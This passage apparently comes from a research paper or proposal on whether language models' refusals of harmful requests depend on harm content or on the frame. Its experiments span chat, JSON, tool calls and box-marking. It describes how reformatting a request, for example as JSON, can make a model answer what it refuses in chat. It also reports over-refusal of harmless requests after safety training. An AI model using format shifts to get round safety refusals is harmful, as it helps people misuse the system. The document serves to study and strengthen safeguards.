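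This randomness distorts measures that keep only the requests a model refused in chat, such as the measure D that Gupta and colleagues used for tool calls. If refusal is partly random, the model's refusal rate in chat can influence D, although they argue that it can't. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of refusing any harmful request, in both chat and JSON, so the frame has no effect. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses 800 in chat. It then answers 20% of those in JSON, or 160, so a fifth of the refusals seem not to carry over. D leaves out the 200 requests that the model answered in chat, even though it refuses 160 of them in JSON.

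Running the requests in chat a second time reveals the problem, because the model answers 20% of the previously refused requests there too. Let p be a request's probability of refusal in chat and q its probability in the new frame. Summing over requests, the apparent failure rate D, the same rate for a second chat run R, and their difference are

D = Σ p(1 − q) / Σ p

R = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

D − R = Σ p(p − q) / Σ p

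D − R is the average gap in refusal probability between the chat and JSON frames, with more weight on requests that the model usually refuses in chat. If JSON lowered the refusal probability from 80% to 70%, D would be 30% and R would be 20%, so D − R would equal the true gap of 10 points.

Gupta and colleagues counted only unsafe tool calls, so a random change inflates their figures only when the model also makes such a call. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the 52% they found in Qwen3 14B, but it could explain part of the values near 10%.

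If the laboratory collects several replies per request in every frame, it can compare the refusal rates directly, without filtering. With 200 pairs of requests, three wordings, seven frames and ten replies for each combination, the test would produce 84,000 replies, not many more than the 70,080 in Larsen's study.

### Step two: following the harm signal

The regression can show that a model responds less to harm in JSON, but not whether it fails to detect the harm or detects it but doesn't act on it. To find out, the laboratory records the model's internal state in each frame at the end of the request and at the last token before the reply. Recording only one could be misleading, as a related result suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent judgments about who wrote a text. Classifiers trained on base models still worked after post-training when applied to states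 from within the text. But at the last token before the answer, the information about authorship became harder to read in four of six model families on at least one set of texts.

The laboratory then trains a harm classifier only on chat requests and tests it, unchanged, in the other frames. The harmless requests in the test have to resemble the harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used such requests across languages and found that harm signals weakened in languages with less training data, which easier harmless examples had concealed. The harm classifier should also do clearly better than a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, since one of these was usually more than 95% accurate at spotting malicious requests in *False Sense of Security*.

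If the chat classifier also works on JSON requests, the model represents something related to harm in a similar way in both formats. A failure is harder to interpret, because a change of format alone can lower a classifier's accuracy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that removing the sentence numbers from a text cut the accuracy of some classifiers from 20.6–28.9% to 11.1–12.2%, although the sentences were the same. Syed and Yasaei found that classifiers for malicious instructions did little better than chance when transferred between chat and tool descriptions, yet moving internal states between prompts still changed the models' predictions. The laboratory should therefore also train a new classifier on JSON requests. If it succeeds where the chat classifier fails, the model still represents the information, but in a different form.

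Another test compares how often the model refuses requests with the same harm classifier score in JSON and in chat. If it refuses less often in JSON, the format probably affects the step from recognizing harm to refusing. But the same score may not mean the same thing in both formats. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a cutoff set on one dataset didn't work on another, and that its classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

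One remedy is to rescale the scores in each frame so that the average harmless request gets 0 and the average harmful request gets 1. Rescaling can hide a real loss, such as JSON halving the distance between harmful and harmless requests, so the laboratory should report both the raw and rescaled scores. It can also ask the model in each frame whether the request could cause harm, using Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test.

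Classifiers can't show whether the model uses the signal, so the last part of this step swaps internal states. The laboratory takes a harmful request that the model refuses when it is written as chat but answers when it is written as JSON. It runs the JSON version and, at the end of the request, replaces the model's state at one layer with the corresponding state from the chat version. The model then writes its full reply.

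If the model refuses after the swap, something in the copied chat state caused the refusal, but it could be information about harm or the chat format. Repeating the swap with the state from the matched harmless chat request separates the two. If only the state from the harmful request restores refusal, that state carried information about harm. If both states restore it, the chat format is enough to cause refusal. The last token before the reply is a poor place for this test because copying the state there may just copy the apology the model was about to write.

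A swap that has no effect is weak evidence, since the relevant information may be spread across several layers or tokens. Researchers can instead switch off parts of the model that handle the format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that switching off the attention heads that select a multiple-choice answer partly restored refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests the answer format had suppressed a refusal the model could still produce.

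### Step three: training copies on different examples

Tests on a finished model can't show which training examples produced its behavior. For that, the laboratory makes several copies of one base model and measures how often it already refuses in each frame. All copies then receive the same ordinary training data, including harmless requests with answers in every frame. They differ only in their safety data:

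- no safety examples
- refusals in chat only
- the same number of refusals, spread over several frames
- documents that discuss the same harmful content and explain the harm, with no dialogue
- the harmful chat requests, each followed by a fixed sentence that has nothing to do with refusing

The unrelated sentence shows whether refusal spreads differently from other replies. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models learned a fixed refusal and a fixed unrelated reply about equally fast, within roughly 100 training steps, and both replies carried over to harmful prompts outside the training set. If the unrelated sentence spreads to new frames as far as refusal does, the spread depends on how the model detects the requests rather than what it learned to say. The documents may not teach the model how to decline in a chat, so the copy trained on them also needs a version with a few chat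 refusals added.

The laboratory leaves at least one frame, such as JSON, and one kind of harm out of all the safety data, then tests each copy of the model on familiar and new harms in both familiar and new frames. If a copy trained in chat refuses new harms in chat but not familiar harms in JSON, refusal is tied to the frame. If it refuses familiar harms in every frame but not new ones, it has learned too narrow an idea of harm. Some frames are closer to chat than others, so the laboratory should repeat the experiment with different frames left out, and with several random seeds.

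Shayegani and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment on Qwen3-VL 8B. They trained one copy on refusals of questions about images and another on refusals of requests to mark a box. Both training sets used written refusals and left out physical danger. The table shows how often each copy refused harmful requests.

| Refusals in training | Boxes, direct harm | Boxes, physical danger | Questions, direct harm | Questions, physical danger |
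|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 9.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 45.7% |
| Questions only | 1.8% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Boxes only | 94.2% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% |

Refusals of questions carried over to a new kind of harm but not at all to box requests, as frame-bound refusal predicts. Refusals of box requests did carry over to questions, but the original model already refused many of those questions.

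The comparison was uneven because the questions-only copy had 20 refusal examples and the boxes-only copy had 100. The training data also included ordinary box requests with answers, which may have taught the questions-only copy to comply with box requests. The boxes-only copy refused 55.0% of the harmless requests in a separate benchmark, up from 15.3%, so some of its improvement may be general over-refusal. In the 80-example pilot by Nawal and colleagues, written refusals partly carried over to tool calls in some models, which also suggests that the result depends on the model and the frame.

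In the reverse test, the laboratory removes the harm from the requests used to teach refusal but keeps their wording, grammar and chat markers, much as Xue and colleagues did. If the copy trained on chat refusals refuses these requests more often than the copy trained without safety examples, it has learned to respond to something besides harm. The laboratory can then reword the requests to test whether vocabulary is the cause, and move them to JSON to test whether the chat format is.

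The laboratory should also try the whole procedure on models whose rule it already knows. It could train one copy to decline every question about gardening in any format, and another to decline them only in chat. Kim and Kim did something similar when they attached refusal statements to single words. If the tests can't distinguish the two gardening models, they can't settle the question for harmful content either.

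### Matching results to the hypotheses

The table combines the three steps for one new frame. "Chat classifier" means the harm classifier trained only on chat requests.

| Refusal in the new frame | Inside the model | After training on chat refusals | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large b, with c and d close to zero | The chat classifier works | Refusal carries over to new frames and new harms | Content-bound refusal |
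| Strongly negative d, though the model does harmless tasks well | Even a new classifier finds little sign of harm | Refusal stays in chat | Frame-bound refusal |
| Strongly negative c, with d close to zero | The chat classifier works, but refusal is lower at equal harm readings | Refusal carries over mainly for the most blatant harm | Harm recognised, refusal uneven |
| Strongly negative d | The chat classifier works, but swapping states has no effect | Refusal stays in chat | Ambiguous: the model may not use the harm signal, or the swap may have missed it |
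| Strongly negative d | The chat classifier fails, but a new one works | Refusal partly carries over | Ambiguous: the model may recognize harm in another form, or the new classifier may detect wording |
| Strongly negative d, and the model does harmless tasks badly | Little sign of harm | Refusal carries over to other frames only | Ambiguous: refusal may be frame-bound, or the model may not understand the request |
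| Refusal of all harmful and no harmless requests in both frames | The chat classifier works | Refusal carries over | Ambiguous: refusal may be content-bound, or the requests may be too easy |

A model may match different rows in different frames. For example, it could recognize harm but rarely refuse when it has tools, and fail to recognize the same harm in a language it barely knows. If the model refuses everything harmful, more difficult requests can resolve the ambiguity. It is harder to resolve a case where the harm signal is readable but no swap makes the model act on it, because the signal may matter at a layer or token the researchers didn't try.
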